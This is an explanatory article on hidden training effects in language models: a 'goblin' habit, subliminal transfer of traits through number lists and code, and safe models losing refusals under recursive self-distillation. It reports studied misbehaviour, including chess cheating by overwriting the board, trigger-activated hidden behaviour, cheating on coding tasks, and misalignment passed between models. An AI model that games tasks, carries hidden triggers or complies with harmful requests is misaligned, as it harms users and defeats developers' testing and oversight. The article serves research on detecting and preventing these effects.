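An instruction like this leaves the trained habit in place. OpenAI published a command that removes the ban, for users who wanted the model to mention goblins again. The effectiveness of such instructions matters more when the habit is dangerous. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to accept harmful requests, and without a system prompt it accepted them every time. An instruction to refuse cut this to 26%, but the model had accepted none before this training.

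Removing the reward deals with the cause more directly, provided no other reward favors the same words. The filter catches only the words on its list, so it would miss any other tic that the playful style had produced and nobody had spotted yet. A longer list also removes good examples, as the frog examples show.

Zhao's team tested a more general remedy, which penalises the model during training if its answers under the default prompt change. With this penalty, Qwen3-4B still learned to mention goblins under the training prompt, but the rate under other prompts fell from 39.4% to 4.5%. In the coding experiment, the penalty cut cheating to 0.2% or less under every prompt and kept most of the improvement in accuracy. Developers can use the penalty without knowing in advance which habit to look for, which is an advantage over a word filter. But they have to decide which earlier behaviour is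 worth preserving, and if the starting model already mentions goblins, the penalty will help preserve that habit.

### Why anyone noticed

Because "goblin" is easy to search for, OpenAI could look for it in live traffic, rollouts and fine-tuning data, and compare one release with the next. Arena, a site where users compare models, used its own traffic to plot creature words across GPT models and confirmed the pattern. It was also fairly safe to use Codex in the investigation, because a person can check whether an answer contains a word.

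Users also helped, although the first complaints were about overfamiliarity, not goblins. By the time of GPT-5.5, people were posting examples. Futurism's *Creature Feature* reports that users saw the model call software bugs goblins and gremlins, and that one got "goblin with a flashlight" in a message about a bug fix. The first count included goblins only because one researcher had seen a few and was curious enough to ask.

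Even this habit was easy to miss with the wrong test. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a forum post written just before OpenAI's explanation came out, describes about an hour of short, single-question tests. Asked ten times for a creature beginning with G, GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" every time. Asked ten times what it would want to discuss about fantasy and adventure, it never mentioned goblins. The author took this as evidence that the training rewards had not caused the habit, reasonably assuming that such a habit would show up in answers to simple questions. But a commenter who had asked GPT-5.5 for a wry sense of humour and told it that the goblins were welcome found that they then appeared in every other turn of the conversation.

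If the Nerdy reward had instead favoured answers that sounded slightly more certain than the evidence allowed, researchers would have had no word to search for. Many users like a confident answer, so few would have complained, and a researcher who came across three such answers would have had no reason to think them strange. Some traits would be even harder to find, because they can pass between models through training examples that show no visible sign of them.

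OpenAI's method of comparing answers to the same task would still work for overconfidence, but only if someone could first identify the overconfident answers. With millions of rollouts, a model would have to do this, and it might have the same bias toward confident answers as the reward.

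## Traits carried by data that looks unrelated to them

OpenAI could search its training data for "goblin" because the word appeared there. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) showed that a trait can also pass from one model to another through data that contains no visible trace of it. The researchers instructed a model to love owls, had it write lists of numbers, and trained a second model on the lists. The second model named the owl as its favourite animal far more often than before. The researchers called this effect subliminal learning, and *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the paper in April 2026.

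### The experiment with number lists

The team began with an ordinary assistant model, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. In the system prompt, they told one copy, the teacher, that it loved owls, and they asked it to continue lists of numbers such as 285, 574, 384. They discarded any reply that broke a strict format, which left only numbers and punctuation. A second copy, the student, had no owl prompt, and they trained it to imitate the remaining replies by supervised fine-tuning. They then asked the student about its favourite animal in many wordings.

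Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), a press release on the *Nature* paper, reports that student models named their teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time. A student whose teacher had no favourite gave the same answers 12% of the time. Both students had trained on number lists, so training on number lists alone can't explain the difference.

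*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that asking a student model for its favourite animal doesn't show whether it has acquired the teacher's preference for owls or only the concept of an owl. A student that mentions owls more often in every context would get the same score as one that prefers them.

The team also tested a more serious trait, using a teacher model that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code. The filter removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but the student still produced harmful answers.

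Few companies would train a model on random numbers, so the results for code and reasoning matter more in practice. Students also picked up a teacher's favourite animal from code it wrote. In another experiment, a misaligned teacher solved maths problems and wrote out its reasoning. The researchers trained a student only on solutions with the right answer and harmless reasoning, but it still became misaligned, while students of well-behaved teachers did not. Hughes used one of the violent model answers, *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep*, as the headline of a news article.

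### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain these results. If a teacher and a student start with identical parameters and the teacher then moves slightly from that starting point, one small training step on the teacher's outputs cannot move the student away from the teacher.

Let Δ be the change in the teacher's internal numbers. Let J be a table of how much each output, on the training prompts, changes when each internal number changes. For a small Δ, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about JΔ. As Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, set out, a student that takes one step to close this gap changes its own internal numbers by

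δ = ηJᵀJΔ

where η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. To compare the two changes, multiply them together entry by entry and add up the results:

Δ · δ = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

A negative total would mean that the student had moved away from the teacher. The right-hand side is a square multiplied by a positive number, so the total can't be negative.

Suppose a model has two internal numbers and one output. Raising the first number by 1 raises the output by 2, and raising the second by 1 raises the output by 1. The teacher's numbers have gone up by 0.1 and 0.3, so its output is 0.5 higher than the student's. Training narrows this gap by raising each of the student's numbers in proportion to its effect on the output, perhaps by 0.10 and 0.05. Both numbers have then moved in the same direction as the teacher's, though not by the same amounts.

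If the student had a different starting point, raising the first number might lower its output. The student would then lower that number to match the teacher, moving it the wrong way.

The proof holds whatever the training prompts are about. It also covers the trait itself in one simple case, where the teacher was changed by a single small step that made it more likely to answer "owl". The student's step then makes "owl" more likely too, or leaves its probability unchanged to a first approximation. The probability stays unchanged if, for example, the teacher's change doesn't affect its answers to the training prompts, because the student then has nothing to learn from.

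The theorem covers only one small training step by the student, while real training takes thousands. It also assumes that the teacher's weights have changed. In the main owl experiment, the teacher got its preference from a system prompt, which left its weights unchanged.

### A student that never saw a digit

Cloud and colleagues showed that the effect is not limited to language models by reproducing it in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) ran this experiment 100 times to test whether the theorem's one-step result holds over a full training run.

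The network has thirteen outputs, ten for the digits 0 to 9 and three spare ones with no assigned meaning. The teacher was trained on labelled images of digits, using only the first ten outputs. The spare outputs changed anyway, because all thirteen depend on the same inner layers. The student started as a copy of the untrained teacher. It learned to match the teacher's three spare outputs on 60,000 images of random noise, and never saw a digit or a label.

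On real digits, the students were right 55% of the time on average, compared with about 10% for guessing. Individual runs ranged from 26% to 76%.

At each step, Kitkana and Arora compared the direction that best matched the spare outputs with the direction that would best improve digit recognition. The two were almost unrelated, with an average similarity of 0.0075 on a scale from −1 to 1. But the similarity was positive on 78% of steps, and this small effect added up over the run. When the researchers removed the shared part of each step, accuracy fell to 10%, even though the students matched the spare outputs just as well.

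A student model that shares its teacher's starting point doesn't always acquire the teacher's faults. Zhang and Chen trained a teacher to confuse trousers with sandals in pictures of clothes, then trained a student only on the teacher's outputs for digits. The student acquired about 41% of the fault in a small, simple network, but almost none in a convolutional network, a type designed for images. The fault transfers only if it affects the outputs that the student imitates, and in the convolutional network it barely did.

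### Why filtering by meaning fails

A filter for owls looks for words or ideas connected with owls. The number lists contain none, but the owl prompt slightly changes which numbers the teacher produces. Cloud and colleagues asked language models to find the hidden traits in the data, with and without examples, and neither method worked reliably. They also read many of the lists themselves and saw no sign of the traits.

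*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) explains how a change in number choices can carry a preference for an animal. A steering vector is a fixed set of values that researchers add to a model's internal activity to shift its behaviour. The team found that an instruction such as "You love cats" acts much like a steering vector. It makes the model favour cats and, as a side effect, changes the numbers the model writes. A student that starts from the same model can reproduce those numbers by learning a similar shift, which also makes it favour cats.

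To test this, the team removed the shift from the teacher's internal activity while the teacher wrote its lists. Almost none of the trait then reached the student. When the team added the shift to a model that had no instruction about cats, that model's lists passed on the preference.

This explanation also accounts for the owl teacher, whose internal numbers never changed, and it helps predict which traits will pass to a student. Adding the steering vector for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs to Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B did not make the model favour that animal, and no student acquired any of those preferences.

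Ordinary prose can also carry a trait from one model to another. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), student models trained on a teacher model's faithful paraphrases of other text. The students' preference for dolphins, the teacher's favourite animal, rose by 19.1 percentage points when the text was unrelated to dolphins and by 18.1 when it contradicted the preference. Filtering the data to keep only text hostile to dolphins would therefore have made almost no difference.

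A statistical filter might do better, but researchers disagree about what it should look for. Schrodi and colleagues, as summarised in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, traced the effect to rare places in the text where teachers with different traits would write different tokens. Hiding those places from the student removed most of the transfer. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found a much simpler signal in some small models: how often the teacher used each number. When they replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that matched only those frequencies, three versions of a model called Pythia kept 40% to 92% of the effect, but four OLMo models kept only 5% to 36%.

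Other defences change the training instead of the data. One is inoculation prompting, where the student's training examples include the instruction that produces the trait. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) notes that the existing preventive methods work only if the developer knows which trait to prevent. Kitkana and Arora tried a method that doesn't require knowing the trait. It penalises the student for moving away from its starting behaviour early in training. With this penalty, average accuracy on digits fell only from 55% to 49%.

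Deleting every model-written answer about refunds might therefore not be enough for the phone company. If the model that wrote the answers tends to promise refunds, its answers about opening hours could in principle pass on that tendency. In the toy calculation, the screening rate s would be close to zero for this route, even if the filter caught every false promise.

### Skills, triggers and cheating

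A favourite animal is a very simple trait that a one-line prompt can produce. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley et al., 2026) tested more complicated traits in Qwen models. One teacher had learned to count letters in a list of words, and its student trained on the teacher's answers to unrelated requests. Another teacher answered in French whenever the prompt contained a woman's name, and its student trained only on number lists. A third cheated at chess, for example by overwriting the position on the board, and its student also trained on number lists.

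| Trait | Teacher | Student | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts letters correctly | 95.2% | 59.8% | 27.3% for the starting model |
| Answers in French after a woman's name | 95.5% | 23.5% | 0.0% after a man's name or no name |
| Tries to cheat at chess | nearly always | 58.3% | 10.9% for the starting model |

The chess result is closest to the behaviour that worries developers. Students whose teachers had no tendency to cheat tried to cheat in at most 7.3% of games, so training on numbers alone did not cause the cheating. The French result is a warning for anyone who tests models, because the student behaved normally unless the prompt contained the trigger.

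These results also complicate the steering-vector explanation. The best single vector Dubiński's team could find raised letter-counting accuracy to only 48.8%, lower than the accuracy the student reached by training on unrelated text.

For the chess result and the main French result, the students were trained on both the teacher's finished lists and the probabilities the teacher gave to its most likely next tokens, which carry much more information. With the lists alone, it took fifty times as many examples to pass on the French habit, which peaked at 17.0%.

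Every student in the table showed the trait less strongly than its teacher. The French habit fell to about a quarter of its original rate in one generation. If it fell by the same proportion again, the next student would answer in French about 6% of the time. A trait passed on through subliminal learning would therefore tend to fade over generations unless training also rewarded it.

The reward can carry a hidden trait. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, a student model trained only on its own answers, and a judge model with a hidden trait scored each answer once. The trait reached the student through the scores. When the researchers removed the difference between this judge's scores and another judge's, the transfer stopped.

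A student may also learn a trait similar to the teacher's instead of the teacher's own. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested preferences for thirty colours and found that they spread within clusters of similar colours. Sometimes a preference for a similar colour transferred more strongly than the teacher's own preference. A developer who tested a student only for the teacher's known fault could miss a similar fault.

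### Conditions that weaken the effect

*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) repeated the original experiment and confirmed its central result. The strength of the effect depended on the trait, the task and the model, and some models did not show it at all.

Part of the variation comes from the training method. Many of these experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small add-on to it. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect was strongest with a medium-sized add-on and disappeared when they retrained the whole model. However, Tang and colleagues later retrained a whole small Pythia model and found transfer. The title of Nief's paper is therefore too strong, although full retraining may still weaken the effect in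 larger models.

How strongly a trait shows also depends on the system prompt. Nief's team trained a Qwen student on numbers from a teacher that favoured wolves. The student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when given the same system prompt as in training, but in 12.9% without a system prompt, not far above the original model's 8.9%. This might protect users whose prompts differ from those in training, but a developer who tests under a different prompt could also miss the trait.

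All of these experiments are limited by the fact that the researchers planted the traits. They chose traits that are easy to measure, often made them very strong, and knew what to test for. The experiments show that a fault can pass invisibly, but not how often this has happened with faults that arose by accident in a company's own models.

### Do a company's successive models share a starting point?

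Cloud and colleagues found that the effect largely disappeared when the teacher and student came from different models. Training on numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher changed another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but not a Qwen model. Dubiński's team found the same pattern in letter counting. A student based on NVIDIA's Nemotron scored 9.5% after training on a Qwen teacher's answers, compared with 9.8% before, although it could learn the task from direct examples.

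In this literature, a shared "base model" often means whatever model the teacher and student both started from, which may already be a finished assistant. In self-distillation, the two always share a starting model. They also share one if the phone company's developer adapts the same purchased model every year, using answers from last year's version as training examples, or if a large company builds several releases on one base model. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 passed preferences to each other in the original experiments, and Cloud and colleagues think this is probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint.

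When a company trains a new base model from scratch, or a model of a different size, it may still fine-tune the new model on the old one's answers, but signals specific to the old model should have much less effect. Visible habits can still carry over, because a model can learn to write "goblin" from examples that contain the word, whatever its starting point.

Later work has loosened this condition. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, the *Nature* version, allows base models that are either the same or "behaviourally matched". In *Learning Through Noise*, Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026) found that the two networks in the digit experiment did not need closely matched starting points, provided that their final layers were compatible.

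Tang and colleagues tested the condition most thoroughly. They trained students on number lists from Pythia teachers and counted how many ended up with a stronger preference than every comparison student. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% did, with a typical gain of 35 percentage points. When the two models had different starting weights and had been trained on text in a different order, 19% did, with a typical gain of 0.8 points. One student in that group gained 61 points, so a small typical gain doesn't rule out a large transfer between two particular models. But these models are tiny by current standards, and the strongest transfers between different Pythia models often came after training so long that it worsened the students' general use of language.

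In another method, on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its probabilities for each next token. With this method, a preference for bears passed even between different models, in 26 of 30 pairings. The probabilities can include the word "bear" even when the text never does, so this transfer is easier to explain than transfer through number lists. When Tang and colleagues removed animal names from the probabilities, almost nothing passed from a small Pythia model to a larger one. They note that developers increasingly use this method in post-training, so a filter that checks only the text would leave much of the signal in place.

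A developer can avoid part of the problem by checking the teacher model instead of its output. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* suggests recording which model produced each piece of data and testing that model for unwanted traits. The phone company's developer would test last year's support model for false promises before training on any of its answers, even those about opening hours.

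## A safe model that turns unsafe by teaching itself

Testing the teacher model can catch only faults it already has. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026), Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang took two models that refused most harmful requests and trained them on their own answers, which were safe at the start. The only outside feedback was a harmless word or phrase such as "Excellent". After 80 small training steps, one of the models complied with 94% of the harmful requests in a standard test, up from 26%.

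The method is recursive self-distillation, where each updated student becomes the teacher for the next round. The team calls the gradual loss of safety progressive misalignment. Subliminal learning requires a teacher that already has the trait being passed on, but here nobody had planted an unsafe trait in the model.

### One round of training

Each round uses a request x, a cue f and an answer y. At each position t in the answer, let pₜ be the model's probabilities for the next token when it has only the request and the answer so far (the student), and qₜ its probabilities when it also has the cue (the teacher). Training measures the gap between them with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

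KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(v) log[p(v) / q(v)]

The sum runs over every possible token v. The result is zero when the two sets of probabilities match, and positive otherwise.

The team tested two versions. In on-policy self-distillation, the student writes the answer, and the loss (the quantity that training reduces) is

L(on) = E[Σₜ KL(pₜ ‖ qₜ)]

In off-policy self-distillation, the teacher writes the answer and the two sets of probabilities swap places:

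L(off) = E[Σₜ KL(qₜ ‖ pₜ)]

E is the average over answers the student or teacher might write. Both losses add up, token by token, how much the cue changes the model's predictions. Each update treats the teacher's predictions as fixed, because the model could otherwise reduce the loss by learning to ignore the cue.

In an on-policy round with the cue "Excellent", the model gets a request for help hacking someone's account and refuses. The software places "Excellent" after the refusal, as if a user had praised it, and has the model score the same refusal again. With the cue, the word "sorry" might get a probability of 97% instead of 96%. One small update then moves the model's predictions without the cue towards its predictions with the cue. The updated model answers the next request and scores that answer.

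In an off-policy round, the model answers with the cue in its prompt, and the update then trains it to give the same answer without the cue.

### Twenty requests and a word of praise

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the 20 training requests, which covered weapons, violence, crime, hacking, self-harm and attempts to talk the model out of its rules. The main models were Alibaba's Qwen3 14B and Microsoft's Phi-4 14B, each with about 14 billion parameters. Both responded safely to all 20 requests at the start, but Phi-4 often did so by answering a harmless question instead of refusing. For example, when asked how to steal a company's data, it explained how the company could protect it.

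The team used three fixed cues. "Excellent" and "I like Owls" have no obvious connection to harmful requests, and adding either one to the prompt left the original models' compliance about the same or lowered it. The third cue, "Do not help with my request", was a control that should make the models safer.

The results come from two sets of harmful questions, neither of which contains the training requests. SORRY-Bench has 440 questions, and a judge model marks each answer as a refusal or compliance. StrongREJECT has 313, and a judge model scores each answer's harmfulness from 0 to 1.

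Off-policy training with "Excellent" raised compliance on SORRY-Bench from 26% to 94% for Phi-4 and from 31% to 97% for Qwen3. Off-policy training with "I like Owls" raised Phi-4's compliance to 89%. On-policy training with "Excellent" raised compliance less, to between 47% and 57%, although "I like Owls" raised Qwen3's to 73%. The control cue lowered compliance or barely changed it.

Neither model was entirely safe before the training. Each complied with more than a quarter of the requests in SORRY-Bench, so the training may have strengthened an existing tendency. In the toy calculation, p would have started at about 0.3.

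Developers are more likely to train on messages from users than on one repeated word. The team therefore replaced the fixed cue with messages from a simulated user, played by the smaller Qwen3 8B. One version was an enthusiastic learner, and the other cared about practical usefulness. Both had instructions to accept refusals. Qwen3 14B's compliance still rose from 31% to as much as 64% with off-policy training and 55% with on-policy training.

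These users were harmless in tone, but they did not consistently favour safety. In the on-policy version, they had to say something positive about every answer, so they praised refusals at first and unsafe answers later. In the off-policy version, they asked in advance for clear, accessible explanations, a request that might itself favour explaining over refusing.

The set-up resembles one in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), where Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues trained models on about 14,000 real conversations, using each user's next message as the cue. The models generally got better at following instructions and mostly kept their other abilities. But the main benchmarks covered instructions, writing, maths, code and knowledge, and did not test whether a model still refuses harmful requests. The researchers warned that users' messages could encourage a model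 to break its safety rules.

Larger models changed more. Off-policy training with "Excellent" made the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, slightly safer. It made the largest, with 32 billion, much less safe, raising its scores by 64 percentage points on SORRY-Bench and 65 on StrongREJECT. Part of the difference is that smaller models complied with harmful requests more often before this training, so they had less room to get worse. SORRY-Bench scores also have little room to rise further, since the 14B model gained 66 points, so the benchmark can't show much about how the effect would grow in models larger than 32B.

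After training, the models scored about the same as before on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions on things like length and format. A developer who looked only at these scores would have no reason to suspect a problem.

Each compliance figure comes from the checkpoint with the worst combined safety score on a separate set of questions. The team first excluded any checkpoint that gave broken answers, such as one word repeated endlessly, more than 5% of the time. Choosing the worst checkpoint is a reasonable way to find out how bad the problem can get, but a developer choosing a model for release would look for the safest one. The choice of checkpoint can't explain the whole effect, because the team chose the control models in the same way and their compliance did not rise. Models trained for long enough produced nonsense,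 so a developer who let the process run on would end up with an obviously broken model.

### When the effect did not appear

Plain supervised fine-tuning on safe answers did not make the models unsafe. When the team trained fresh copies to imitate the answers that the original models had written with the cue in place, compliance fell slightly. Compliance also did not rise when the team ran off-policy self-distillation with a frozen teacher, which stays the same as the original model throughout. The safe answers and the cue were therefore not enough to make the models unsafe unless the teacher changed along with the student.

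Earlier experiments suggest something similar. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) planted one of seven traits, such as sycophancy or superstitious optimism, in a model. They then trained a series of models, each on the outputs of the one before. When every new model started again from the original, the traits mostly faded or held steady. The trait clearly grew in only 12 of 270 trials with model-written documents.

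The traits did grow reliably under one kind of preference training. Each round trained the latest model to favour its own answers over the original model's, and the next round continued from the updated model. When every round started from the original model instead, the growth mostly disappeared. But supervised fine-tuning in a similar set-up, where each round also continued from the last model, did not have the same effect, according to the team's online summary, also called *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*.

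When a company keeps updating one model for months, its training is closer to the version of the experiment in which traits grew. Training each release from a new base model is closer to the version that started over each time.

Roe and colleagues also found that as traits grew stronger, the models' writing usually became less clear. One model answered almost entirely in emojis, a problem any company would notice before releasing it. The models Abdel Sadek's team reported on, however, could still follow instructions and solve maths problems.

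The choice of training requests mattered as well. In early trials, Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that training on randomly generated harmless requests did not make the models unsafe. They then searched a larger set and found some harmless requests that did. They also tried mixtures of harmful requests and ordinary ones such as "How many days are in a leap year?" The table gives compliance on SORRY-Bench after training with "Excellent".

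| Training requests | Phi-4, off-policy | Phi-4, on-policy | Qwen3, off-policy | Qwen3, on-policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26% | 26% | 31% | 31% |
| 15 harmful, 5 harmless | 99% | 79% | 88% | 49% |
| 10 harmful, 10 harmless | 94% | 98% | 84% | 48% |
| 5 harmful, 15 harmless | 90% | 75% | 72% | 14% |
| Harmless only, found by search | 70% | 70% | 83% | 53% |

Adding harmless requests gave Phi-4 no clear protection. Qwen3 became safer in one case, when it was trained on-policy with mostly harmless requests. The figures for the mixtures come from one training run each, with different training settings, so small differences between them mean little.

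Harmless requests found by search had a weaker effect on StrongREJECT than on SORRY-Bench. Off-policy training raised the StrongREJECT score to 24% for Qwen3 and 21% for Phi-4, while on-policy training did not significantly raise Qwen3's score. Many of the answers that SORRY-Bench counted as compliance were therefore probably not very harmful.

The results with harmless requests are still the most troubling part of the paper, because a developer who read the training text might see only correct answers about leap years. With harmful requests, the model trains on refusals at first, but once its answers turn unsafe it trains on those too. A developer who read the later rounds would notice the unsafe answers and could discard them. But finding the harmless requests took a deliberate search, so the experiment is little evidence of how often a developer would choose such a set by accident.

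### How a harmless cue might have this effect

The team thinks the cue may slightly change the probabilities of an answer's first few words, with each round building on the change. Measurements on Qwen3 fit this explanation. As training went on, the model's predictions diverged from the original model's mostly in the first few tokens. Earlier research that the team cites found that safety training mainly affects those opening words, so a model that doesn't open with "I'm sorry" may go on to comply.

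An invented example shows how a small change could build up. Suppose a model starts its answer to a harmful request with something other than a refusal 1% of the time, and the cue multiplies the odds of this by 1.2. If the student fully matches the teacher, one round raises the share to about 1.2%. The student then becomes the new teacher, and the cue multiplies the odds by 1.2 again. The share would be about 28% after 20 rounds and about 71% after 30. With a frozen teacher, it would stay at about 1.2% after the first round.

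The example assumes that the cue pushes towards compliance from the start. But when the team added "Excellent" or "I like Owls" to the original models' prompts, compliance stayed about the same or fell. The experiments don't settle whether the push changes direction during training or begins too small to show up in a compliance rate.

The result for "I like Owls" is also surprising because Kleine Buening and colleagues found that a user's next message produced almost no training signal when it had nothing to do with the model's answer. Repetition may help explain the difference. The on-policy runs with "Excellent" and "I like Owls" went through the same 20 requests between 20 and 50 times, so even a very small signal could have added up.

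Other researchers were already slowing the teacher's changes for practical reasons. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, normally use a moving average of the student's recent versions as the teacher. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) describes the same approach and an alternative that blends the current teacher with the original one, and reports that both make training more stable. A slow-moving teacher falls between the frozen and fully updated teachers that Abdel Sadek's team tested, and their results don't show how slowly it would have to change to keep the model safe.

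A frozen teacher doesn't prevent every unintended change either. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, had a model write maths solutions with a correct solution already in its prompt. The new solutions contained about 9 words such as "wait" and "maybe" per answer, instead of 182. The researchers then trained the original model on 800 of these solutions, all of them correct. The model learned to write as though it already knew the answer, and its score on a difficult maths competition fell from 55% to 20%.

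### Filtering training requests

The method for finding risky harmless requests can also work in reverse, as a filter. It starts with a measure of how strongly the model prefers compliance to refusal on a set of harmful questions:

J = average of [log π(y⁺ | x) / |y⁺| − log π(y⁻ | x) / |y⁻|]

Here x is a harmful question, y⁺ is a compliant answer from a model that has already become misaligned, and y⁻ is the original model's safe answer. π is the probability the current model assigns to each answer, and dividing by the answer's length in tokens stops long answers from dominating. J rises as the model becomes more likely to comply.

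For each harmless request, the software works out how one round of self-distillation would change the model's internal numbers. It then estimates the effect on J:

s = ∇J · Δθ

Δθ is the change in the internal numbers, and ∇J is the rate at which J rises with each one. Suppose a model has only two internal numbers, and J rises by 3 for each unit of the first and falls by 1 for each unit of the second. If a question about leap years would change the two numbers by 0.02 and 0.01, its score is 0.06 − 0.01 = 0.05, which predicts a small move towards compliance. If a request to describe a foggy morning would change them by −0.01 and 0.02, its score is −0.03 − 0.02 = −0.05, which predicts a small move towards refusal. The calculation doesn't use the topics of the requests directly.

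To find risky requests, the team trained on those with the highest scores and recalculated the scores every 20 steps. To test the filter, the team trained for 200 steps on the 20 harmless requests with the lowest starting scores. Qwen3's compliance fell from 31% to 28% with off-policy training and to 23% with on-policy training. Phi-4's compliance rose from 26% to 55% with off-policy training and to 47% with on-policy training.

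The Phi-4 result is hard to reconcile with the early trials, in which random harmless requests did no damage. The requests that the filter rated safest should have been at least as harmless. The scores may have become outdated, since the team calculated them only once and the model kept changing. It is also possible that random requests would have harmed Phi-4 in a run of 200 steps.

Even a reliable version would need a misaligned model to supply the compliant answers, so the developer would have to produce the fault before filtering for it. It would also predict only one kind of change, so the phone company's developer could not use a filter built to protect refusals to check whether a request makes false promises about refunds more likely.

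### How close this is to frontier training

Companies use self-distillation in released models. *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from the coding company Cursor, gives the example of a model that tries to use a tool that doesn't exist. At that point, the training software inserts a reminder listing the available tools, and the model with the reminder serves as teacher for the model without it. Cursor applied the method to many behaviours, including coding style and communication. But each inserted hint targets a particular mistake in a single turn, and the method is one part of a larger reinforcement learning run.

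Most of the distillation described in Hugging Face's overview of current models, *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), differs more from the experiment. For models such as DeepSeek-V4 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, developers first train separate specialists in areas such as maths and code, then distil them into one student. These teachers are separate models, so they don't change with every step the student takes. In the experiment's controls, that change was necessary for progressive misalignment.

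Frontier models are also much larger than 32B. The trend with size is concerning, but it covers only one model family. Frontier models' training data is far more varied than 20 requests, and it usually includes examples that teach the model to refuse. None of the mixtures in the experiment included training meant to preserve refusals. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) describes using self-distillation for that purpose, with a frozen teacher instructed to refuse harmful requests. It suggests gradually updating the teacher in future work, which would bring the method closer to the recursive version.

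Ordinary distillation can weaken refusals too. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that students trained on harmless tasks became more useful but also more willing to comply with harmful requests. The frozen-teacher result therefore shows that recursion was necessary in one experiment with 20 safe answers, not that a fixed teacher is safe in general.

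A rise in compliance from 26% to 94% would be very hard to miss in any test that uses harmful requests, and developers of frontier models run such tests before release. The change would go unnoticed only if the developer tested nothing but ability. A similar change in a trait with no standard test would be harder to catch, but the experiment does not show that one would occur. Not every method in which a model learns from its own outputs has the same effect. Africa and Mani, in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested seven methods that train a model to give consistent answers, using 108 models with planted faults, and found that the results varied widely.

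Frequent updates leave less time for testing. Cursor's *Real-time RL for Composer* describes a product that learns from users' reactions through reinforcement learning. Each update takes about five hours, including Cursor's evaluation suites, and the company can release several a day. If a product on that schedule used recursive self-distillation, every update would need a refusal test, because Qwen3 lost nearly all of its refusals in only about 120 training steps.

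## How much research OpenAI and Anthropic give to agents

People's chances of noticing a fault like this depend partly on how much of the research they still do themselves. Most of the published figures on this come from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on September 6, covers its research staff's work up to mid-August. Anthropic published figures in June and again in September. Nearly all of these figures measure activity, such as hours, experiments and lines of code, which a company can count automatically. It is much harder to measure whether the research made progress, or how carefully anyone read it.

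### Agent time at OpenAI

In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour. A workday here is eight hours, so this is about 25 hours of agent time for each day a person worked. Before June, the agents' total was smaller than the people's.

This figure measures how long the agents ran. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, calls it more than three days of "research output", which is a much stronger claim. An agent that spends six hours on a mistake adds as much to the total as one that spends six hours finding an improvement.

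Agent use also varies widely around the average. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median member of the research staff, which includes managers and people who build infrastructure, used more than $600 of agent work a day, and the top tenth each used more than $7,000. Someone at the top end has more than ten times as much agent work to check as a typical colleague, in the same number of hours.

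The number of experiments per person also rose, and in August it reached its highest level since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. Use of Codex grew over the same period, but so did OpenAI's computing power, by a lot, so the increase can't be attributed to agents alone.

To find out what the agents were doing, OpenAI used a scheme from the research group Epoch AI to sort the text they produced. The scheme divides AI research into deciding what to work on, designing the work, building code and datasets, running training and tests, analysing results, and communicating them. Between January and August, the agents' output grew in every category. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January. Technical help and the monitoring of training runs also grew noticeably, while high-level planning remained a tiny share of the output.

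The growth in monitoring matters most for drift. A researcher who leaves an agent to watch a run overnight relies on it to recognise what is worth reporting. An agent watching only for crashes and falling scores would not have reported the reward that favoured goblins, because that run was working normally.

Agents could have a large influence on plans despite the small share for planning, because OpenAI measured that share in tokens. "Use last month's best rollouts as training examples" is a plan of eight words, but the code to carry it out might run to thousands of lines. Still, the figure agrees with OpenAI's own account, in which people make the main decisions about research and release.

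Agents have also replaced some of the help researchers used to give each other. Attendance fell at several teams' office hours for troubleshooting experiments, and one team stopped holding them. Posts to one of the main technical support channels also fell. Relying on agents saves time, but a colleague helping with a broken experiment may also notice something else odd about it, as one researcher did with the goblins.

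OpenAI's figures on finished tasks better show how much of the work people still do. The company used a model to classify whether agents had succeeded, and counted only tasks where it could find evidence of the true outcome. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

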